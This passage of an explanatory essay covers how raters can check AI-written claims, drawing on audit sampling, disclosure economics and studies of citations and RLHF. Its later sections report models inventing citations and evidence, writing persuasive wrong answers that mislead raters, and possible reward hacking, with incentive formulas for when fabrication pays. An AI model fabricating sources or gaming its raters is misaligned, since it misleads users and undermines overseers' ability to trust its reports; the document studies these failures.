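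Choi and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers, for which GPT-5.5's true accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 human labels divided equally among the confidence groups, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points. When larger groups received proportionally more labels, the error was 2.46 points. The groups differed greatly in size, so equal division put too many labels in small groups that barely affect the overall estimate.

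A plain random sample of 200 answers would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so equal division is worse than ignoring confidence. Proportional division is modestly better than a plain sample, which would need about 250 labels to match it.

The other option that Choi and colleagues consider is to have a second model judge all the answers. People then have to measure how often the judge is wrong. If it accepts a share s of the correct answers, a share α of the wrong ones and a share q of all answers, the true accuracy is

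(q − α) / (s − α)

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct answers, 60% of wrong ones and 88% overall. Then 80% of the answers are correct. If human labelers had put the acceptance rate for wrong answers at 50% instead of 60%, the estimate would have been 84%. The closer the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers (s and α) are, the more such errors matter and the more human labels it takes to avoid them.

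Using a judge saved human labels in only 6 of 56 judge-model pairings on one benchmark, and in none on a harder benchmark that includes images. These counts leave out the expense of running the judge and the work of finding enough wrong answers to test it on. A judge can look accurate and still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but accepting every answer would have been right about 81% of the time. Using it as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

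### Clustered errors and unchecked claims

Errors in an AI-written report often have a common cause, such as a source the model misread. Suppose the flood report draws ten claims from each of 40 sources, and the model misread two sources so badly that all 20 claims from them are wrong. A random sample of 55 claims is as reliable as before, because the calculation doesn't depend on which 20 are wrong.

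But checking 55 scattered claims means opening many sources, which is slow, so the rater may prefer to pick six sources at random and check all ten claims from each. Although that makes 60 checks instead of 55, the chance of missing both bad sources is 34/40 × 33/39, or 72%. To bring it below 5%, the rater would have to check 31 of the 40 sources. Lonkar likewise warns evaluators not to treat pages from one document or invoices from one supplier as independent observations.

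Common causes also limit what the sample can show about other reports. The 55 claims came from the flood report, so they support a conclusion about that report. The same model might make a different mistake in a report on schools.

Even for the flood report, the audit supports a conclusion about the error rate, not about each claim. Choi and colleagues distinguish what the labels establish on their own from what random selection adds. Without random selection, finding 55 claims right proves only that at least 14% of the report is right. Random selection makes it unlikely that 20 or more claims are wrong, but up to 19 of the 345 unchecked claims could still be false. If the council's decision depends on one of those 345, someone has to check that claim itself.

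## What a self-interested speaker shows when little can be checked

Since around 1980, economists have studied how a writer who expects only a few checks decides what to claim and what to show. Audit sampling doesn't address this question, because it estimates the errors in a report that already exists. The economists' models have a *speaker*, who wants a request granted, and a *listener*, who wants to grant it only if it is justified. The speaker corresponds to the prover and the listener to the verifier. In most of these models, the speaker says whatever is most likely to get the request granted, whether or not it is true.

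### Cheap talk and hard evidence

A statement is *cheap talk* if anyone can make it without giving anything up, whether or not it is true. A job applicant's claim to have been an excellent employee is an example. *Hard evidence* is something that only some speakers can show, such as a reference from a former employer that a poor employee couldn't have got.

Cheap talk can carry information when the speaker and the listener partly want the same thing. But *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) explains that it can't influence a yes-or-no decision if the speaker always wants a yes. Suppose an employer hired 60% of the applicants who said one thing and 40% of those who said another. Every applicant, good or bad, would switch to the first statement, so the employer would learn nothing from it. In *equilibrium*, where nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, every statement must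 give the same chance of being hired.

### Why silence is bad news

With hard evidence, even silence can be informative. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, now called *unravelling*, in 1981.

Suppose used cars have a quality from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and buyers pay £1,000 per point of expected quality. Every seller has a certificate that proves the car's quality and chooses whether to show it. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would pay £3,000, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show their certificates. Silence would then mean a car of quality 1 to 3, worth £2,000 on average, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs too. The remaining cars would be worth £1,500 on average, so sellers with a 2 would also show theirs. Only sellers with a 1 would stay quiet, so buyers can treat silence as proof of a 1.

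The argument holds only if showing the evidence costs nothing, the speaker can't fake it, and the listener knows that the speaker has it. If half of all sellers have no certificate, whatever their car is like, a silent seller may have nothing to show. Sellers who can prove a 3 or better still do so, but those who could only prove a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and silent sellers get about £2,570 for their cars. Sellers of bad cars gain at the expense of sellers of good cars who can't prove their cars' quality. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) gets a similar effect by assuming a small chance that evidence never reaches the public.

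Listeners also have to be sceptical enough. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) reviews laboratory experiments in which speakers disclosed less than the theory predicts and listeners weren't suspicious enough of what speakers left out. Speakers disclosed more when people played repeatedly and learned the results.

Unravelling also assumes that the speaker can prove everything that matters and that the listener can take in all the evidence. A listener with time for only one piece of evidence can't assume that whatever the speaker leaves out is unfavourable to the speaker.

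### One check for two facts

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who must decide whether to accept a speaker's request. Whether the request is justified depends on two facts, or *aspects*. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check only one. The listener first commits to a rule that sets out what the speaker may say, which aspect the listener will then check, and which results lead to acceptance. The speaker knows the rule and makes the statement most likely to succeed. The best rule minimizes the probability that the listener accepts an unjustified request or rejects a justified one.

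In one of their examples, the police are holding a suspect because of what two witnesses said. The suspect's lawyer claims that the witnesses contradict each other. The judge wants to release the suspect only if that claim is true, but has time to investigate just one witness. Suppose each witness described the getaway car as red, blue or green, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The witnesses agree in three of these and contradict each other in six.

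Investigating one witness helps the judge only if the judge can compare the result with something the lawyer has said. By itself, the fact that the first witness said "red" doesn't show whether the second one did.

| Judge's rule | Expected mistakes in nine cases |
|---|---|
| Release the suspect whatever the lawyer says | 3 |
| Release if the lawyer can point to a witness who didn't say "red" | 2 |
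| Ask the lawyer what both witnesses said, toss a coin to choose one, and release if the lawyer was right about that witness | 1.5 |

Under the second rule, the judge wrongly releases the suspect when both witnesses said "blue" or both said "green". Under the third, a lawyer whose witnesses both said "blue" has to lie about one of them, perhaps by claiming "blue" and "green". The coin exposes the lie half the time. The same is true in the other two cases where the witnesses agree, so the expected number of mistakes is 1.5.

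### Mistakes that no rule can avoid

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better than this. Consider three of the nine cases:

- The first witness said "red" and the second said "blue", so the judge should release the suspect.
- Both said "red", so the judge should not.
- Both said "blue", so the judge should not.

In the red-and-blue case, the lawyer makes whatever statement works best, and a lawyer in either of the other two cases can make the same statement. The judge can discover that both witnesses said "red" only by investigating the second, and that both said "blue" only by investigating the first, but can't investigate both. So each time a lawyer makes this statement, the judge either refuses a justified request in the red-and-blue case or would have granted an unjustified one in at least one of the other cases. The probabilities of a mistake in the three cases must therefore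 add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the *L-principle* because the three cases form an L in a table of all the combinations.

The same reasoning applies to red and green, and to blue and green. Adding the three inequalities counts each case of agreement twice and each of the three contradictions once:

(mistakes in the contradictions) + 2 × (mistakes in the agreements) ≥ 3

The total number of mistakes is therefore at least 1.5, which the coin toss achieves. That is one case in six.

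A rule that doesn't use chance gets each case either right or wrong, so it makes a whole number of mistakes, here at least two. The gap between the best such rule and the coin toss widens as the number of possible descriptions grows. With ten colours, there are 100 combinations, and the best rule without chance makes nine mistakes, while the coin toss makes five.

Chance doesn't always help. Suppose each of two aspects has a value from 1 to 5, and the request is justified if the total is at least 7. The listener can accept only if the speaker shows a 5. This rule wrongly rejects 3 and 4, 4 and 3, and 4 and 4, and wrongly accepts 5 and 1 and 1 and 5. No rule makes fewer than these five mistakes in 25 cases. A high value is informative by itself here, whereas no single colour could show that two witnesses disagreed. But with three aspects, chance can help even when the request depends on a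 simple count. If an applicant needs good results in at least two of three earlier jobs, the employer can ask for the names of two good ones and call one at random. This rule makes 1.5 mistakes on average in eight cases, while the best rule without chance makes two.

For two aspects, the best rule makes mistakes at most a third of the time. If a share δ of all requests is justified, rejecting everything is wrong with probability δ. Checking a random aspect is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2, since it always accepts justified requests and rejects the others at least half the time. The smaller of these two probabilities can't exceed 1/3. But the random check is a weak certificate, because a speaker who has to lie about only one aspect gets through half the time, which makes the soundness error 50%.

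### When one test reveals everything

The judge has to make a yes-or-no decision. When the speaker's reward is more gradual, a listener can sometimes learn everything from one check, as Carroll and Egorov (2019) find in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*.

In their example, a firm wants to know how good an applicant is at maths and at coding, but has time to test only one. The applicant wants the firm to believe that the total of the two scores is as high as possible. If the applicant picks the test, the firm learns the higher score and knows only that the other is lower. The firm does better by asking the applicant what share of the total comes from maths, giving the maths test with that probability, and then working out the total from the share and the one score.

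Suppose the true scores are 0.6 for maths and 0.3 for coding, which add up to 0.9.

| Maths share claimed | Total inferred after a maths test | Total inferred after a coding test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (true) | 0.6 ÷ 2/3 = 0.9 | 0.3 ÷ 1/3 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1/2 | 0.6 ÷ 1/2 = 1.2 | 0.3 ÷ 1/2 = 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3/4 | 0.6 ÷ 3/4 = 0.8 | 0.3 ÷ 1/4 = 1.2 | 0.9 |

A lie makes the applicant look better after one test and worse after the other, and the testing probabilities make these effects cancel out on average, so the applicant gains nothing by lying. An honest answer lets the firm work out both scores exactly.

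Carroll and Egorov prove that when the parts add up to the total impression, the only probabilities that work are those where the chance of checking each part equals its share of the total. Auditors who use monetary-unit sampling do something similar for a different reason. They draw large invoices more often because errors in them matter more, whereas the firm tests the larger score more often to remove the gain from lying.

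The method fails if the applicant's reward jumps at a threshold. Suppose the firm hires anyone who seems to have a total of at least 1. Our applicant, with 0.9, would never get the job by being honest, but by claiming a maths share of one half would seem to have 1.2 half the time. With two skills, some method can reveal everything exactly when

V(both skills) ≤ V(only the first) + V(only the second)

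where V is the applicant's reward for what the firm believes. The condition holds when the skills can stand in for each other, and fails when each is worth much more in combination with the other. If a job requires both, an applicant with only maths will claim to have both unless the firm always tests coding. One with only coding will do the same unless the firm always tests maths. The firm can't always test both, so it must accept some mistakes, as the judge does.

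### Naming the best attributes

Ball and Gao drop the assumption that the listener commits to a rule. Their speaker sells a product at a fixed price, and each of its attributes is either good or bad. The buyer can check one attribute before deciding whether to buy. In what they call a *top-k equilibrium*, the seller names the k best attributes without saying which are good. The buyer checks one of these at random and buys only if it is good.

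In Ball and Gao's numerical example, there are four attributes, the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from zero to four, and each good attribute is worth 1 to the buyer. Their formulas give the results below. Prices are in the same units as the attributes' values, and the last row applies to prices above 1, since below that the buyer would buy without any check.

| Attributes named | Highest price at which this works | Chance of a sale | Expected number of good attributes after a good result |
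|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 80% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 70% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 60% | 2.9 |
| None | 3.00 | 50% | 3.0 |

Before any check, the buyer expects two good attributes. A good result for an attribute picked at random raises this to three. An equally accurate check of the one attribute the seller names as best raises it only to 2.5, because any product with at least one good attribute would pass. At high prices, 2.5 isn't enough for the buyer, who would rather check an attribute the seller didn't name. The seller then has to name more attributes to get the buyer to check one of them.

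Guidance from a biased seller can still help the buyer. At a price of 2, the buyer's average gain is 0.50 without guidance and 0.53 if the seller names three attributes. The seller would rather name two, which leaves the buyer's average gain at 0.50 but raises the chance of a sale from 60% to 70%.

A single check can also do only so much to separate good products from mediocre ones. A seller whose product has three good attributes can copy a seller whose product has four, and the buyer will notice only by checking the one bad attribute. If the buyer always buys a product with four good attributes, they must therefore buy a product with three at least 75% of the time. By the same reasoning, they must buy a product with two at least half the time and a product with one at least a quarter of the time.

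### Who should choose what the listener checks?

For a total of two values, it makes no difference in theory whether the speaker or the listener chooses the evidence. If the listener's rule is to accept only after seeing a 5, a speaker who has one will show it, and a listener who asks where it is will find it. Burdea and colleagues describe a second paper by Glazer and Rubinstein, from 2006, in which the speaker picks the evidence and the listener's best result is the same as when the listener picks.

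The choice does matter for the two witnesses. If both said "blue", a lawyer who can choose would claim that one said "blue" and the other "green", then invite the judge to investigate the one he reported truthfully, so the lie would never come out. The judge's best rule would then be to demand a witness who didn't say "red", which leads to two mistakes instead of 1.5. Similarly, the job applicant in Carroll and Egorov's example can set the probability of each test but mustn't pick the test itself.

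#### The Nottingham experiment

In the first version of their paper, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) reported an experiment with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, a sender received two cards with values from 1 to 9 and told a receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The receiver saw one of the cards and then accepted or rejected the hand, earning 50p for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. The sender earned 50p whenever the receiver accepted. In half the sessions the sender chose which card to show, and in the other half the receiver chose.

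In theory, the receiver's best rule is to accept only if one of the cards is at least 7. Against senders who always do what is best for themselves, this rule is right for 66 of the 81 possible hands, or 81%. Rejecting every hand would be right 56% of the time.

| | Sender chooses the card | Receiver chooses the card |
|---|---|---|
| How often the choice fell on the higher card or higher claim | 96% | 65% |
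| Bad hands with a card of at least 7 that receivers accepted | 68% | 44% |
| Bad hands without such a card that receivers accepted | 14% | 23% |
| Right decisions overall | 76.7% | 78.2% |
| Right decisions if receivers had followed the best rule | 82.2% | 84.8% |

The first row covers only cases where the sender claimed a good hand and the two values differed. The difference in right decisions, 1.5 percentage points, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The lack of a clear difference agrees with the theory, but with only eight independent groups of players in each version, the experiment could have missed a small advantage. Who controlled the check changed which mistakes receivers made. Senders with one high card did better when they could show it, and senders with two low cards did better when receivers chose.

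The last row assumes that receivers also rejected every hand the sender admitted was bad. Where receivers chose the card themselves, it assumes they rejected every claim the check proved false as well. The results are slightly better than the theoretical 81%, partly because senders admitted to nearly a fifth of their bad hands, which a purely selfish sender has no reason to do.

When receivers could choose which claim to check, most of them chose somewhat at random, and they picked the lower claim about a third of the time. Choosing by coin toss would have been right 79.2% of the time, compared with 84.8% for always checking the higher claim and requiring a 7. Most bad hands had no high card, so a sender who claimed one was often making it up. As with the demand for a 5, checking at random doesn't help when a high value is informative by itself.

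Receivers also did not account enough for who had chosen the card. Suppose the receiver picks a card at random and it is a 6. The other card is at least 5 with probability 5/9, so the hand is more likely good than bad. If the sender picked the 6, the other card is almost certainly no higher, and only three of the eleven hands whose highest card is 6 total at least 11. The receiver should then reject, but when senders claimed a good hand and showed a 6, receivers accepted more than 40% of the time.

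The 2023 version enlarged the experiment to 540 people and added sessions in which the receiver saw neither card. Receivers earned significantly more when they saw a card, and again their earnings did not differ significantly by who chose it.

### Setting the rule in advance

Glazer and Rubinstein show that the best rule can be an equilibrium even if the judge cannot commit to it. If lawyers whose witnesses agree are equally likely to lie about either one, the judge has no reason to prefer either witness and may as well toss the coin. A claim that passes the check is then four times as likely to be true as false, so releasing the suspect is right. But Burdea and colleagues point out that the card game has many other equilibria that are worse for the receiver, and that players have no obvious reason to settle on the best one.

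Commitment also protects the receiver from making exceptions that look reasonable. Under the best rule for the card game, the receiver rejects two 6s, although they add up to 12. If only senders with two 6s claimed to have them, the receiver would want to accept the claim. But if the receiver accepted it, a sender with a 6 and a 1 would make the same claim and hope that the receiver checked the 6.

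If a rule makes every speaker honest, the listener expects every check to confirm what the speaker said and may stop checking, as Carroll and Egorov note for checks that take a little effort. Once speakers notice, they have a reason to lie again. A rater who reads an answer before deciding whether to check it faces the same problem, and could avoid it by fixing the probability of a check beforehand. The rater can even announce that probability, as long as the model finishes its answer before the random draw that decides whether the answer is checked.

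In these models, speakers know the truth about themselves. A language model may make honest mistakes, and a rule that treats any mismatch as a lie can punish them. Carroll and Egorov see this as a weakness of methods in which the listener assumes the worst after a failed check. Their method with the maths share is less sensitive to mistakes, because a small error in the applicant's answer leads to only a small error in the firm's estimate.

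Unravelling suggests that when a rater doesn't know what a model found in its search, the model's silence is only weak evidence against its claim, just as a seller's silence is weak evidence when the buyer doesn't know whether the seller has a certificate. Silence is stronger evidence when the rater asks for something the model could easily show if the claim were true. For example, suppose a model cites the fall in injuries on Mill Road and has the whole council report. If it doesn't give the total for all ten roads when asked, the rater has good reason to suspect that the total is unfavourable.

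## What raters lose when evidence only persuades

A rater who never asks for the total for all ten roads may still find the Mill Road figures convincing. When evidence persuades without passing a check, the rater may accept more false claims, and the rater's approval may become a weaker sign that a claim is true. If a company then trains a model on that approval, the training rewards claims that look supported, even if they aren't. Any of these three losses can occur without the others, so an experiment that measures one doesn't establish the rest.

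Suppose a rater judges 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. The table shows the rater's decisions without evidence, and three ways they might change once every answer comes with evidence the rater doesn't check.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 36 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 75% | 2.0 |
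| The rater becomes more generous to every answer | 54 of 60 | 18 of 40 | 75% | 2.0 |
| The rater turns down answers whose sources look dull | 27 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 69% | 1.5 |
| The rater accepts almost anything with a citation | 54 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 63% | 1.1 |

The generous rater accepts six more wrong answers, but an accepted answer is as likely to be right as before, and total mistakes fall from 36 to 24. The rater who dislikes dull sources accepts no more wrong answers, but rejects so many right ones that an accepted answer is less likely to be right. In the last row, the rater accepts more wrong answers and an accepted answer is also less likely to be right.

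The table doesn't show the damage from training, because that depends on how the rater would judge answers the model doesn't yet give. A rater may judge today's answers accurately because the model cites only what it has found. If an irrelevant citation would raise a wrong answer's chance of acceptance from 30% to 45%, training on this rater's verdicts will favour irrelevant citations, even if the model hasn't produced any yet.

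### When fabrication pays

Suppose a user asks for a source and the model doesn't have one. It can make one up or reply "I don't know". A made-up source earns a reward of 1 if the rater accepts it and 0 if the rater catches it, which happens with probability q. The honest reply earns a. On average, fabrication earns 1 − q, so it pays whenever

1 − q > a

If "I don't know" earns a reward of 0.2, the rater has to catch at least 80% of fabrications to make honesty the better policy. Reinforcement learning makes the reply with the higher average reward more common, so the model doesn't need to plan any of this.

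q is the product of how often the rater checks and how often a check exposes the problem. A rater who looks up a tenth of the citations and recognizes nine out of ten fabrications among them has a q of 0.09. A program that compares every quotation with its source, as in GopherCite, raises q to 1 for invented words, so a model never gains by inventing a quotation.

Catching every fabrication may not be enough if the model can guess. Suppose a citation that the model half remembers has probability g of being real. Giving it earns

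g + (1 − g)(1 − q)

on average. With q at 1, this is simply g. If g is 0.3 and "I don't know" earns 0.2, guessing still pays, because a wrong guess costs nothing beyond the lost reward.

### How readers respond to citations

People check few citations when nothing obliges them to. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online to each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive zero, one or five citations. Some participants got "valid" citations, the top Google results for the answer, while others got random citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

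The researchers counted a check whenever a participant hovered the mouse over a citation, which revealed its web address. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. Even if every check exposed a fabrication, q would be 9.8%, and "I don't know" would have to earn more than 0.90 to be a better choice than fabrication. A web address can reveal that a source is about the wrong subject, but it would seldom expose an invented paper on the right subject. Raters whose instructions tell them to open the sources may do better than these participants.

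Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for demographic differences, Ding and colleagues estimate that citations added 0.39 points and that answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with valid ones. This leaves answers with random citations about 0.13 points above answers with none. That gap is not much larger than the standard errors of the two estimates, about 0.09 each, so it is weak support for the abstract's conclusion that even random citations raised trust.

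When people checked answers with random citations, their ratings averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking may have removed the benefit of a random citation. But people rated checked answers lower in general, which Ding and colleagues interpret as a sign that people check when they already have doubts. The experiment also measured only trust and didn't grade the answers, so it can't show whether citations made people believe more falsehoods.

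Preferences matter more directly for training, because reward models learn from them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, set up a public website where people put questions to two unnamed models with web search and voted for the better answer. In seven weeks they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score s and, in its usual form, predicts the winner by

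P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βx))

Here x is the standardized difference between the two answers in some feature, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, β was 0.21, so people tended to prefer the answer with more of them. For length, β was 0.33.

The researchers then took about 800 conversations and had a language model compare each claim with the page it cited. Citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant citations had one of 0.27. If two models are otherwise equal, a one-unit advantage in either kind of citation gives a model about a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

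This result may differ from the lower trust in random citations that Ding and colleagues found because many of the irrelevant citations in *Search Arena* were near misses, such as a page on a related subject or a source that supported slightly less than the answer claimed. Those are much harder to notice than a link taken from another question. The coefficients are also only correlations, and users may have preferred answers with many irrelevant citations for other reasons. Miroyan and colleagues didn't treat the preferred answer as the correct one. On a sample of 100 votes, experts agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties.

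A reward model trained on such votes would score irrelevant pages nearly as high as supporting ones. Since irrelevant pages are easier to find, training with this reward would do little to make a model keep looking for a page that supports its claim.

### Does training on approval make errors harder to catch?

In the best-known experiment on this question, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged models' answers before and after the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models in the paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters each.

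In one task, QuALITY, the model answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answers. Raters were 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, APPS, the model wrote programs, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether each one was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. Wen and colleagues used 250 questions for each task and measured false positives only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

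| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Mistaken judgments overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, a reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| QuALITY, a reward model trained on general chatbot votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| APPS, a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

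The usually quoted increases, 24.1% for QuALITY and 18.3% for APPS, are percentage points from the first and last rows. The models' accuracy hardly improved, but people approved of their outputs 6 to 14 points more often. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on QuALITY before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward.

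Before training, the QuALITY model already invented evidence for its answers, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing. It once defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, which persuaded an evaluator to agree. The programs also became harder to read after training, so the students relied more on running tests, and wrong programs often passed every test a student wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the tests in the original dataset. An untrained model's more readable attempt passed 58.3%, but often failed the student's first test. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on actual correctness, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

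#### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for QuALITY never received the passage, so they judged each argument from only the question, the two answers and the argument itself. The model being trained received only the opening of the passage. Another model estimated that this was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

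They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they cut the passages again but kept the other changes. The model then learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result depended partly on the older model or on other details of the set-up.

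Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments, the one with general chatbot votes, and didn't repeat the human ratings. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how much the 2024 results show about ordinary training. They found milder flaws in the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off.

In the fabrication formula, q is 0 for a reward model without the passage, because it can't catch an invented quotation. Fabrication then earns more than honesty whenever the honest reply would get less than full reward. The experiment therefore illustrates what training can do when the reward depends only on how convincing an argument sounds. Its designers told critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't read long documents either. That fairly describes some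 raters, but a rater with three minutes can at least search a passage for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do.

A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found a similar divergence between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of answers the top rating, a reported 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements, as the Mill Road answer does.

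### What happens when users ask for citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of the same incentive in publicly available models. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. A made-up citation looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it, so rewarding a model for citing sources could also reward it for inventing them. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis methods before asking the models any questions.

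The 900 questions cover American federal case law, academic papers and medical research. A third have well-known sources, a third have real but obscure ones, and a third have no correct source at all. The twelve models come from three families, each at four stages: the *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, then a version trained to imitate good answers, one trained on preferences, and the final release. Every model answered every question with four different prompts:

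- the question alone
- a request for at least two academic citations
- permission to admit uncertainty, with a warning that this was better than guessing
- a request for a long answer that didn't mention sources

This produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. Database searches, and then a language model with web search, checked whether the cited works existed. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one fabricated citation, and an answer without citations counted as honest.

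| | Question alone | With a request for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% fabricated | 0.8% fabricated | −8.3 points |
| Models after further training | 34.2% fabricated | 73.7% fabricated | +39.5 points |

The study's main result is the 47.8-point gap between the two changes. Answer length doesn't explain the gap, because trained models fabricated 28.4 points more often when asked for citations than when asked for a long answer.

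The fall among base models is less impressive than it looks, because they often ignored the request and cited nothing. It also didn't persist when Naboulsi added three more models. One of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated in 47.8% of its answers to the plain questions and in 71.7% when asked for citations. With all fifteen models, the gap between trained and base models was 41.5 points, and nearly all of it came from the rise among trained models.

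#### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi predicted that further training would raise fabrication most for the real but obscure sources. A model probably can't recall these, but a plausible citation would look right. Fabrication on questions about obscure sources rose from an estimated 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the last stage of training. But it rose about as steeply for well-known sources, and the difference was not statistically significant.

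With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had registered, so the first null result was weak evidence. With fifteen models, the chance was 83%, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. This is moderate evidence against the idea that models fabricate selectively where they are least likely to be caught.

The timing also suggests that something other than preference training started the problem, though preference training may have made it worse. Most of the increase had happened by the end of the imitation stage, before preference training began, when the odds of fabrication were about ten times those of the base models. They rose to seventeen times after preference training and did not increase further in the final stage.

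#### A careless judge

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model to stand in for a rater who never looks anything up. It used only the number of citations, their format, and whether the authors and journals sounded plausible. On a family of models it hadn't been trained on, it preferred the final release to the base model in 85.8% of 3,600 pairs.

Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations. In the 904 pairs with equal citation counts, it fell to 51.6%. Of these, 856 were ties, and the preference model favoured the final release in 38 of the other 48. The result shows what a careless judge could reward, but not what the companies' raters actually rewarded. The *Search Arena* votes are better evidence that people also favour answers with more citations, though the voters were volunteers on a website.

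#### One annotator and a rival explanation

Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used to test the automatic checker, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. On a sample of 150, the checker flagged 78% of the citations Naboulsi had labelled fabricated, and 78% of the citations it flagged had that label. Partway through the study, the checker became more likely to flag citations, but statistical tests showed no sign that this affected some training stages more than others.

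The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, because they depend on a correction that Naboulsi made after finding that the databases had wrongly confirmed some citations. Without it, the 47.8-point gap shrinks to 33.5 and the 28.4-point difference from long answers shrinks to 12.6, though both remain large. The study tested only openly available models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, not the leading commercial systems.

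The most serious rival explanation to reward hacking is ordinary instruction-following. Further training teaches models to do what users ask, so a model that can't look anything up will still produce two citations when someone asks for two, even if no reward ever favoured false ones. When told they could admit uncertainty, the models included a citation in 31.9% of answers, compared with 67.7% for the plain questions. This drop is what one would expect if the models were mainly following instructions, though it doesn't rule out reward hacking.

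Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be a form of reward hacking, but that the study doesn't prove it. Proving it would require changing the reward. For example, a researcher could train two copies of a model with the same instructions, penalize fabricated citations in only one, and ask both for sources. If models fabricated citations only to obey instructions, the two copies should do so about equally often.

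### When unchecked evidence is still informative

Evidence that nobody checks can still be a good reason to believe a claim. Suppose an honest model cites a source only when it has found one, and it finds one for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A citation then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If training teaches the model to attach a citation to everything, the ratio falls to 1. A rater who sees a single answer with a citation and doesn't open the source can't tell which model wrote it.

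Reputation can keep a speaker honest even when checks are rare. Suppose being caught also costs the speaker R in future approval. Fabrication then pays only if

(1 − q) − qR > a

With q at 0.1 and a at 0.2, fabrication stops being worthwhile once R exceeds 7. A historian who would lose their career for inventing an archive has much more than that at stake, so their footnotes are informative even to readers who never visit the archive. The same footnotes from an anonymous stranger would be closer to cheap talk.

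This protection depends on readers remembering what they catch. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who had looked at a random citation trusted the chatbot's next answers about as much as before, so the chatbot's R was close to zero. A model in training also differs from the historian, because losing reputation affects its behaviour only if the company turns that loss into a lower reward.

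An experimenter can test whether evidence helps raters check an answer or only persuades them by swapping the source. Different raters see the same answer with its real source, with a near miss (a source on the same topic that doesn't support the answer), or with no source. If approval is about as high with the near miss as with the real source, the raters are responding to the presence of a citation. Near misses make a better test than random links, which people can spot from the address.

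The swap test covers only the raters, and the model may change too. Experts with plenty of time can detect this by grading a random sample of answers from before and after training, including answers the raters rejected. Comparing their grades with the raters' verdicts gives the likelihood ratio of an approval, which is how much more likely raters are to approve a right answer than a wrong one. If approval rises during training and the ratio holds steady, the evidence still carries information, but if the ratio falls towards 1, the model has learned to persuade the raters without being right more often.

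## Training models to give evidence that can be checked

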